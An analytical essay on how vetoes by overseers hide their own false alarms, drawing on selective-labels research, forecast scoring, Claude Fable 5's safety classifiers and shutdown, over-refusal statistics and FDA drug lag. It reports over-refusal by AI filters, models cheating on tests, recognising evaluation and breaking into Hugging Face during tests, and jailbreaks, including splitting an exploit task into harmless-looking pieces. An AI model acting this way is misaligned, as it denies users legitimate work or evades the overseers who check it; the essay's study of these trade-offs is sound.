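# Calibrating cautionary vetoes from AI systems and safety evaluators

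## Why a veto hides its own mistakes

A veto is a decision by an overseer to stop, delay or restrict an action someone else wants to take. The overseer may be a drug regulator that withholds approval, a judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial, a software classifier that refuses a chatbot user's request, or a team of evaluators that holds up the release of a new AI model. Each veto rests on a prediction, often unstated, that the action is likely enough to do harm to justify the veto. This prediction is the veto forecast.

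A veto prevents the event that would have tested the forecast behind it. When an overseer allows a dangerous action, the damage is visible and people ask who allowed it. But blocking a safe action looks the same as blocking a dangerous one, because no damage follows in either case. Critics of regulators often argue that this difference makes overseers too cautious. Others reply that overseers mostly face pressure to approve, from people whose money or rank depends on it. The dispute applies to AI in two ways, because AI systems now both issue vetoes and are subject to them.

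### Four outcomes, two of them visible

An overseer can err by vetoing an action that would have done no serious harm (a false alarm) or by allowing a harmful one (a miss). These two errors, along with correct vetoes and correct approvals, make up a four-cell table.

| | Action would do serious harm | Action would do no serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Blocked** | Correct veto (outcome never seen) | False alarm (outcome never seen) |
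| **Allowed** | Miss (harm appears) | Correct clearance (no harm appears) |

The outcomes in the lower row all become visible, at least where harm is quick and easy to trace. The overseer was right in one cell of the upper row and wrong in the other, but an observer usually cannot tell which, because that depends on what would have happened without the veto. Occasionally, evidence comes from elsewhere. A manuscript that one publisher turns down may sell well for another, and a drug that awaits approval in one country may already be on sale in a neighboring one.

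Lakkaraju and colleagues described this problem for machine learning in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Selective labels are data in which outcomes (the "labels") exist only for the cases a decision-maker allowed. Their main example was bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to return for a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) applies this to the risk-assessment tools that courts use. These tools predict missed court dates and new crimes, but detention removes those outcomes from the data for everyone in jail. A closely related problem in medicine has an older name, verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) recounts that Begg and Greenes described in 1983 how estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy become biased when doctors send only some patients for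 the definitive test.

An automated overseer that learns from its own record can fail to correct its errors. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) considers an AI design in which a gate decides which candidate actions the system executes. The gate's training data consist of the candidates weighted by its probability of letting each one through. In the worst case, the gate gives an option a low score and blocks it, never observes the outcome, and so never corrects the score. The same problem affects attempts to replace the overseer with a better one. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decision system it is supposed to improve on. Statistical methods can recover some of the missing outcomes, but all of them need assumptions or extra data.

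### Two overseers and their records

Suppose two overseers each review 1,000 proposed actions, 50 of which would do serious harm. Overseer A blocks 200 actions, including 40 of the harmful ones, and Overseer B blocks 600, including 48 of the harmful ones.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 200 | 600 |
| Correct vetoes (hidden) | 40 | 48 |
| False alarms (hidden) | 160 | 552 |
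| Allowed | 800 | 400 |
| Misses (visible) | 10 | 2 |
| Visible harm rate | 1.25% | 0.5% |

An outside auditor can count harms only among the allowed actions, which gives 10 in 800 for A and 2 in 400 for B. On that record, B looks like a much better overseer. But B also has 552 false alarms to A's 160, and nobody records those figures. The auditor doesn't know that there were 50 harmful actions in total. Based on the visible outcomes alone, A could have anywhere from 0 to 200 false alarms, and B from 0 to 600.

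B may still be the better overseer. Compared with A, B averts 8 more harms and blocks 392 more harmless actions, or 49 needless vetoes for each extra harm averted. That trade is well worth making if the harm is a lethal outbreak and a false alarm delays a researcher by an afternoon, but it is absurd if the harm is a wrongly issued refund. The visible harm rate can't help with this comparison because it leaves out the needless vetoes. It also falls as an overseer blocks more of the doubtful actions, so long as the overseer can rank actions by danger better than chance, and an overseer who blocks everything has no visible harms.

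### Grading a forecast without an outcome

The usual way to check a forecaster is to compare the forecasts with what happened. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If an overseer is calibrated, about one in ten of the actions it rates at a 10 percent risk of harm will cause harm. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known.

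The standard example comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a grade that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau could not improve by "hedging", that is, by forecasting something other than what they believed. In its simplest form the Brier score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, (*f* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. An overseer who gives an action a 10 percent chance of doing harm scores 0.01 if the action proves harmless and 0.81 if it does the harm. (Brier's own version adds the same squared gap for the event *not* happening, so that it runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.)

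Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of harm is *p* and announces *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *f* equals *p*.

Brier scored ten forecasts, covering three occasions with rain and seven without, and got 0.19 on the two-sided version of his score, where lower is better. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart, and so announced 30 percent every time, would have scored 0.42. The score therefore depends on sorting wet periods from dry ones as well as on getting the overall frequency right. In a longer series of 85 forecasts, Brier found that rain followed only about half of those that had put its chance at 80 percent or more. A forecaster can learn from such a result that the scale needs adjusting.

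An overseer mostly cannot score its forecasts for the actions it blocks. Suppose Overseer B blocked those 600 actions because it gave each a 50 percent chance of harm, but only 48 of them, or 8 percent, would have caused harm. B then overstated the danger about sixfold. If B knew every outcome, its average score on the blocked actions would be 0.25, against roughly 0.07 for an overseer who had said 8 percent. But *o* is missing for all 600, so B cannot compute that score. B might have excellent calibration on the 400 actions it allowed, but a good record with low forecasts gives little assurance about the high forecasts on which its vetoes rest.

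Even a better-informed critic cannot easily expose a mistaken veto. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) models a decision-maker who repeatedly accepts or rejects risky projects and an adviser who makes recommendations, both of whom care only about looking good. An outside observer scores each round and averages the scores to try to work out which of the two is better informed. A test that does this exists if the adviser has to commit to a recommendation before the decision, but not if the decision-maker moves first and the adviser responds. In the second case, the adviser may know that the safe choice was the worse one but cannot prove it to a public that never sees how the risky project would have turned out. Critics of a veto are usually in the same position, because they speak after the decision.

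### Why a warning that works looks wrong afterwards

Some warnings are followed by an outcome that makes them look wrong, because people acted on them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts whether patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors who see a high prediction give fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and anyone who later compares predictions with outcomes will conclude that the model overestimated the risk. The models that prompt the most effective treatment may therefore appear the least accurate. Weather forecasts don't have this problem because they don't affect the weather.

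The error can also run the other way, in a case closer to a veto. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent. A transplant patient with severe lung failure gets a prediction of 9 percent, is denied the machine and dies. When the hospital retrains the model on such deaths, the prediction for similar patients drops to zero, which makes the refusal look correct even if it was a mistake.

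So good calibration after deployment is weak evidence that a warning system is useful. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a medical prediction model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decision-making, because using it has not changed the data. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) considers both problems together, in settings such as lending, where a published model changes the population it predicts and the lender observes repayment only from the applicants it accepted.

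The best-known public example is the year 2000 computer problem. Many programs stored years as two digits and might have read "00" as 1900. Organisations in the United States spent an estimated $100 billion on preparations, and the date passed with only minor trouble. As Uenuma (2019) recounts in *20 Years Later, the Y2K Bug Seems Like a Joke*, people were soon calling the problem a hoax. Both the people who had warned about it and those who had scoffed could claim that the outcome proved them right.

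Skeptics of the millennium bug had one good argument, which was that South Korea and Russia did little to prepare and avoided serious trouble. Those countries are the closest thing the episode has to a control group. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* replies that software patches were distributed worldwide, which protected even countries that hadn't prepared, and that code reviews and preparedness exercises gave ample evidence that things would have been worse if nobody had acted. The code reviews deserve more weight than the lack of trouble in January 2000 because they examined the faulty code directly. They are evidence that the problem was real, but it is harder to say whether it was a $100 billion problem.

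### Three claims that are easy to run together

Complaints about over-cautious overseers often combine three claims, namely that errors of caution are unseen, that overseers therefore lean towards caution, and that they lean too far. Only the first claim follows from the four-cell table. An overseer might know about the hidden row and allow for it, or might fear an angry applicant more than an unknown victim, so the other two claims need evidence.

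There is a theoretical reason to expect even an overseer who fears no blame to lean somewhat towards caution. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, analyses the "hot stove effect", in which learners avoid whatever has gone badly. They correct their over-favourable opinions through further trials but keep their over-harsh ones because they gather too little new evidence. In Denrell's illustration, an option has a true average payoff of zero. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first two results averaged above zero, but only once more if they did not. A starting average of +1 shrinks to an expected average of 1/6 over twelve trials, while a starting average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3 over three. Across all possible starts, with payoffs that have a standard deviation of 1, the final average is −0.141 and 59 percent of learners finish below zero,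 even though each averaged their results correctly.

For an overseer, the option is a type of action, such as answering questions about a particular class of chemicals, and two bad early experiences could lead to years of near-total refusal. The bias fades with more trials, but an overseer who stops allowing the type altogether gets no more trials. Denrell also finds, however, that learners who update by Bayes' rule, and so discount small samples properly, have no bias on average. Most of them still end up too pessimistic, but a minority are too optimistic by a larger amount, which brings the average bias to zero.

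Laboratory evidence for a lean toward caution is mixed. In *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012) gave some participants feedback on every decision and others feedback only on the cases they accepted, much as an employer learns only about the people it hires. When 50 or 80 percent of cases merited acceptance, participants with one-sided feedback accepted fewer than those with full feedback. When only 20 percent did, the two groups accepted about the same number. After 300 practice trials, the gap in overall performance was small. The high base rates are the relevant ones where most proposed actions are harmless, as in the example of A and B, so the result gives the lean some support. However, in the earlier *Constructivist Coding*, Elwin and colleagues found that selective feedback did not impair performance. Their participants seemed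 to fill in the missing outcomes from general knowledge of the task. Both studies concern learning, while experiments on blame and accountability concern a different source of caution.

Even a proven lean toward caution might be right, depending on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the example, B's extra strictness was excessive only if a miss was less than 49 times as bad as a false alarm. A complete count of false alarms would not show how much worse a miss is.

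Overseers also face pressure not to veto, because the people who want an action to proceed often pay, employ or outrank them. Those people may be unable to prove that a veto was a false alarm, but they know that it happened and what they lost because of it, while the victims of a miss may not know that an overseer was involved.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year field experiment on how pay affects auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there hired and paid the auditors who checked their emissions. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants violated the standard for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59 percent. Under reformed incentives, the auditors reported more truthfully and the plants cut their pollution. The case also shows a limit of the four-cell table.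 People who breathe in soot can't tell which auditor passed the plant, so these misses were as well hidden as any false alarm until the researchers compared the reports with true emissions.

Concern for reputation can influence officials in place of money. Leaver (2009), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, models public-spirited officials who also want to avoid criticism, and so make decisions that keep interest groups quiet. An earlier version, *Bureaucratic minimal squawk behaviour*, explains that this favours industry because firms publicise the rulings that go against them, and regulators anxious about their next job rule for the firms more often. In data on US electricity regulation, shorter terms of office went with fewer reviews of the companies' rates of return and with higher household prices. This is a correlation across states, which is weaker evidence than a field experiment.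 There seems to be even less evidence on overseers who work for the people they may have to stop, as an evaluation team inside an AI company does.

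## Vetoes by and over AI systems, and what reversals have shown

Claude Fable 5, a language model that the AI company Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, has been involved in vetoes both by and over AI systems. Automated filters stop it from answering some users' requests, and three days after its release a US government order led Anthropic to switch it off for everyone. The overseers who imposed these vetoes later relaxed both. The two cases show what a reversal can and cannot reveal about the original decision.

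### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 has extra safeguards, chiefly classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check conversations for signs of dangerous work. According to Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier fires, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. This fallback, as Anthropic calls it, is a mild veto because the user still gets an answer. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that programmers who used Fable 5 through its software interface got an outright refusal unless they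 had set up a fallback themselves.

Anthropic set these classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company calls these requests the safety margin and says it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. According to a later post on the cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic wants them to block ransomware and the writing of exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), even though professional security testers write exploits too. It wants them to allow debugging and routine patching. The safety margin falls between these groups and includes tasks such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find. The company doesn't consider these tasks very worrying, but it blocks a large fraction of them to be surer of catching dangerous requests.

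Anthropic set a wide margin partly because of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A request that a jailbreak gets only slightly past the classifier probably falls within the margin and does little harm. Anthropic also wanted to release the model soon, before its classifiers could precisely separate safe from dangerous biology. The company says that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A biology student whose questions went to Opus 4.8 was worse off than with an unrestricted Fable 5, but no worse off than if Anthropic had delayed its release.

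At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5 percent of sessions on average. The testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its main index, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned test that gave the model 120 multiple-choice exam questions, reports a much higher figure. The classifiers blocked 43 questions, or 36 percent, including all 15 on high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes. They blocked 11 of 15 questions on virology and none on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

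The unsigned test is a weak source, with 15 questions per subject and a single setup. But its biology result fits Anthropic's later statement that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The blocking is hard to see in an average over all sessions, because most sessions have nothing to do with biology.

The 5 percent figure also counts all vetoes, right and wrong. Suppose one session in 1,000 involves a real attacker and the classifiers catch every one. At a 5 percent rate, they would interrupt 50 sessions in 1,000, and 49 of those would be false alarms. Those interruptions might still be justified if the real attack was on a power grid.

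Users can complain about a false alarm only if they know about the veto. Claude Fable 5 launched with one restriction that users could not see, which weakened its answers to requests about advanced AI development. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Researchers found the policy in the model's long safety document and accused the company of secret sabotage, according to Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible, though it kept the restriction in place.

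### The narrower biology filter

Anthropic revised the biology classifier on 7 August 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that staff rewrote the rules for what it should catch, described harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the system. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent. Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework should now mostly get through, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

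A fall of that size could mean that the classifier had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or that Anthropic had accepted more risk. Determining which requires the miss rate before and after the change. Anthropic says it checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no miss rate in the announcement. In August, Anthropic applied the 85 percent figure to biology fallbacks in general, but in *Made with Fable 5.1*, its September announcement of the next version, it applied the figure to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine.

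The revision does not prove that the first version was a mistake. Anthropic had said at launch that the filter was too broad and that it planned to narrow it, and it had knowingly accepted false alarms in order to release early.

Anthropic has published more about misses in cybersecurity. Users of its programming tool, Claude Code, should see about 60 percent fewer interventions per session from Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards than from the previous ones on Fable 5. Part of that drop comes from a rule change that allows the new model to look for flaws in source code, though still not to write exploits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the classifiers reached the ceiling of a test that measures what share of harmful examples they flag. A score at the ceiling can't show how well the classifiers would do on harder cases, such as requests that an attacker has disguised.

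Outside testers tried such disguises. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 without getting a complete working exploit from it alone. In four sessions, its testers got one by splitting the task into harmless-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. An automated attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan asked the model 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information on two, both dual-use. These results are the closest thing to a published miss rate for the narrower cyber filter, although a determined attacker could spend far longer than 74 hours.

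A classifier's operator has one advantage over a judge who jails a defendant, because the blocked request survives as text. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic required its traffic to be stored for 30 days, partly to help the company find false alarms. A reviewer can read the giraffe question and see that it was harmless. But the text of an ambiguous request, such as one for help growing a virus, doesn't show what the user would have done with the answer.

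### The order of 12 June

The government's veto began with Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and then with the Treasury secretary.

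The next day, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials phoned the company at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived shortly after 5 p.m., requiring a licence for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, to access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented.

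On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, ending an order that had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Officials gave several reasons for the export controls. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) reports that one official said that day that the jailbreak had raised national security concerns and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, perhaps within weeks. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A senior official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* called the controls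 "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, gave a more formal account to a House committee in July. He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). He attributed that analysis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office within the Commerce Department. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

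The jailbreak may have been only the trigger, as relations were already poor after a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, after Anthropic had given more organisations access to Mythos. But a source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that nobody had objected.

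None of these public statements gives a probability of harm or describes the harm specifically enough for anyone to check the forecast later. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that night, said that the letter gave no specific details and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

### What the lifting of the order can show

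Anthropic replied mainly by testing weaker models on the tasks in Amazon's report. It found that several, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. This is better evidence than the reversal itself because it bears directly on the forecast behind the veto. If an attacker can get the same help from models already on the market, withdrawing Fable 5 prevents little harm.

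Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in that conclusion because it had recently filed to sell shares to the public. But it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. The conclusion also has some outside support from Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. In her view, the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask.

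However, the test covers only what was in Amazon's report. A narrow jailbreak might be a sign that broader ones are within reach, and the launch post had disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Officials may have been worried about broader jailbreaks, or about evidence they did not share. If so, they could have been right to act even though the example in front of them was trivial.

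The reversal is harder to interpret because the product had changed before the controls were lifted. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, as Sobhan reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls, but kept the right to reimpose them, after an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. That wording is compatible with either a mistaken order or a sound one that had achieved its purpose.

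If the purpose was to gain a few weeks to strengthen government systems, even a perfectly judged veto would have been reversed. And a lack of attacks after 1 July would be weak evidence about the June version, which the public had for only three days.

Anthropic said the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so the government's veto on one model led to more small vetoes on its users. Anthropic later reversed some of these. Claude Opus 5, a later model, had the same safeguards as Fable 5 except that it was allowed to look for flaws in source code, and in September the company extended that permission to Fable 5.1. Less than three months after the order, a general-release Claude model could do, without a jailbreak, most of what Amazon had used one to extract. This suggests that the behaviour was never very dangerous, but Anthropic, which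 made the decision to allow it, had said so all along.

Much of the detailed public account also comes from Anthropic or from unnamed people on either side. Even the government testers' judgement that the old and new safeguards were both extraordinarily strong appears in Anthropic's post.

Bargaining power affects which vetoes get reversed. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in its latest funding round, could send senior engineers to Washington within two days and had a product that many people missed. A small developer with an equally good case might have stayed blocked. The share of vetoes that overseers reverse is therefore a poor estimate of the share that were false alarms.

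Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the order arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. This criticism holds whether or not the danger was real. Proposed and enacted laws on model release try to supply a formal procedure for such decisions.

### An AI adviser with a risk limit

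*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. One use would be as a guardrail for AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on their own. Before each action, the guardrail would give an estimated probability that the action would cause various harms, and it would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit set by people.

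The estimate would come from two parts. One generates theories that could explain the data. The other answers questions by combining the theories' predictions, giving more weight to theories that are simpler and fit the data better. If a plausible theory implies that an action is dangerous, the danger counts in proportion to that theory's weight, even when the leading theory implies that the action is safe.

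A neural network can only approximate this calculation, so Bengio and colleagues also want the system to estimate its own error and apply a stricter limit when that error may be large. Suppose the limit is a 1 percent chance of serious harm and the estimate for some action is 0.6 percent. The action goes ahead if the plausible range is 0.5 to 0.7 percent, but a cautious rule blocks it if the range is 0.1 to 3 percent.

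Such a rule would block unfamiliar actions most often, so the hot stove effect that Denrell analysed could set in. Bengio and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that this uncertainty comes from limited computing as well as limited data, so more training on synthetic examples can reduce it without anyone trying the action. But they acknowledge that a system can miss a good theory altogether, in which case the range might be narrow and still wrong. They would give the system all existing human theories to start from, but that would only reduce the problem.

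The proposal also deals with predictions that change the outcome, such as a sepsis alert that turns out wrong because it prompted treatment. The system could answer questions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence. This gives the forecast a clear meaning, but the outcome of a blocked action remains unknown.

Scientist AI was a research plan when it was published, so its false-alarm and miss rates were unknown. Filters already in use are simpler. In Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, a probe uses the model's internal activity to pick out conversations related to cybersecurity. A second AI model then examines those conversations, and the two results together determine whether to block. This system sorts requests by type and does not forecast what would happen if the model answered. Its test scores measure how well it follows Anthropic's policy, but not whether the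 policy matches the actual risk.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

Models also refuse requests without a separate classifier. Developers call refusing a harmless request over-refusal. For its September system card, Anthropic tested five of its models on harmful requests and on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It ran the tests without a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and again with the one used in its consumer app. In the table, a miss is a response that helped with the harm requested.

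| Model | Misses, no instructions | Over-refusals, no instructions | Misses, consumer app | Over-refusals, consumer app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0% | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 0.46% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.91% | 0.03% | not offered | not offered |

By this measure the models are hardly over-cautious. Without added instructions, every model helped with harmful requests far more often than it refused harmless ones. The miss rates may overstate the problem, because Anthropic's grading was deliberately strict and counted as misses some answers that discouraged drug use but included procedural detail.

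The instructions in the consumer app cut Fable 5.1's misses from 5.33 to 0.47 percent and raised its over-refusals from zero to 0.34 percent. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common harmful requests are. If one in 1,000 of the sensitive requests the model receives were harmful, then for every million sensitive requests the instructions would prevent about 49 misses and add about 3,400 needless refusals, or 70 refusals for each miss prevented. If half were harmful, the instructions would prevent 14 misses for each added refusal.

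These tests left out the classifiers that Anthropic adds in production, so Fable 5 could score 0.01 percent for over-refusal while its biology filter was blocking questions about giraffes. Anthropic had also reported very low over-refusal in the original June system card. Customers who want to know how often a product will block legitimate work need a figure for the whole system, including its filters, measured on their kind of work.

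The September card includes a partial check of this sort for cybersecurity. Anthropic sampled real traffic and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's. Because an AI grader judged which of another AI system's vetoes were false alarms, the result would not reveal any blind spot the two share.

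### Evaluators with too little time

The argument that AI overseers are too cautious is based mainly on filters. The people who test models before release face the opposite problem. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers say they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. Researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limits. Harder tests are also expensive. One evaluation company was asked to build a test around unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

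The testers depend on the companies they test. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and that "you have to stay on their good side." He attributed the short testing windows and limited access to that dependence. Models also make testing harder by cheating on tests and recognising when they are being evaluated.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 before testers had finished. UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak within what the company called "a brief initial testing window". Anthropic disclosed this and released the model anyway, arguing that no safeguard is perfect and that it aimed to make jailbreaks slow and costly. The launch post does not indicate that the institute objected. A longer window might have shown whether the jailbreak could be completed.

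A shortage of testing time can cause false alarms or misses, depending on what happens to a model when testing is incomplete. If the model can't be released until testers clear it, the shortage delays safe models, but if it is released unless they find a problem, the shortage lets dangerous ones through. Voluntary testing mostly follows the second rule, and a report that finds no serious problem after three days of restricted access is weak evidence of safety.

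Some evaluators think a veto on release comes too late. During safety tests, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model will do harm before release, during training or internal testing.

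## What slow drug approval has cost and what it has prevented

A drug company in the United States can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, whereas an AI company can release a model before outside testers have finished with it. Economists have studied the FDA's veto for more than fifty years. The company tests a compound in animals, then in larger and larger trials on people, and then applies to sell it for a stated use. FDA staff either approve the drug or send back a letter listing deficiencies. The path from first human tests to approval takes about eight years on average, and only one in six drugs that enter human trials is approved, according to *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014).

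Since 1938 companies have had to show that a new drug is safe, and since 1962 they have also had to show that it works. Congress added the second requirement after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, nearly all of them outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had held up the American application and asked for more data. Her veto is one of the few where everyone could see what would have happened without it, because other countries had let the drug through.

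Patients harmed by an approved drug often know what they took, but nobody can identify the patients whom a delayed drug would have saved, so their number has to be estimated. The pharmacologist William Wardell did this for nitrazepam, a relatively safe sleeping pill that reached Britain five years before the United States. According to the economics site Econlib, he estimated that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from less safe drugs in the meantime. That figure depends on how many people would have switched to nitrazepam, which nobody could observe.

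### What the 1962 law did to new drugs

The economist Sam Peltzman published the first large estimate of these hidden costs in 1973, by comparing how many new drugs were introduced before and after the 1962 law. Companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient new to the market) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile in a libertarian magazine, lists Peltzman's conclusions. He concluded that the law and the FDA's enforcement of it had halved the number of new drugs and doubled the cost of developing one. Weaker competition had raised drug prices, costing consumers $50 million a year. By his estimate, the sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented had a net cost of $300–400 million a year. The share of ineffective drugs among new ones, which the law was meant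 to reduce, had not fallen. According to an earlier summary in Reason, Peltzman also considered the benefit of preventing a disaster like thalidomide through two more years of testing.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the law's effect from the effects of other changes around 1962. Peltzman's counts of new chemical entities do support blaming the law, because they held steady at about 40 a year until it passed and then dropped abruptly. But his other category, mostly new combinations of existing drugs, had already fallen from 352 a year in 1955–58 to 239 in 1959–62. Thalidomide would also have made companies and doctors warier even without a new law.

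Raw trends overstate the law's effect even more. A 1985 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts the cost of developing a drug in 1976 at 10 to 20 times its level in the early 1960s. Peltzman attributed a doubling to the law, which means much of the rise must have had other causes or come after the years he studied.

The other weak point is that Peltzman valued drugs largely by what buyers would pay, which is a poor guide if doctors and patients can't tell whether a drug works. The 1962 law led to a review of drugs already on the market, which eventually judged about a thousand of some 3,400 products ineffective, though people had been buying them for years. A fall in the number of new drugs is a loss only to the extent that the missing ones would have been any good, and we can't tell that from the number of drugs introduced.

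Peltzman's estimate is therefore better evidence that the law sharply reduced the number of new drugs than it is for the $300–400 million figure. Officials welcomed neither finding. A 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" the policy community gave attempts to measure over-caution at the FDA.

### Britain as a comparison

Comparing the United States with Britain partly solves the before-and-after problem. British doctors drew on the same science and many of the same companies, but British regulators were more permissive about new drugs and monitored them more closely once they were on sale. *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) compared the two countries from 1962 to 1971 and found that nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. The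 gap became known as the drug lag, and *The drug lag revisited* (Wardell, 1978) extended the comparison to 1976.

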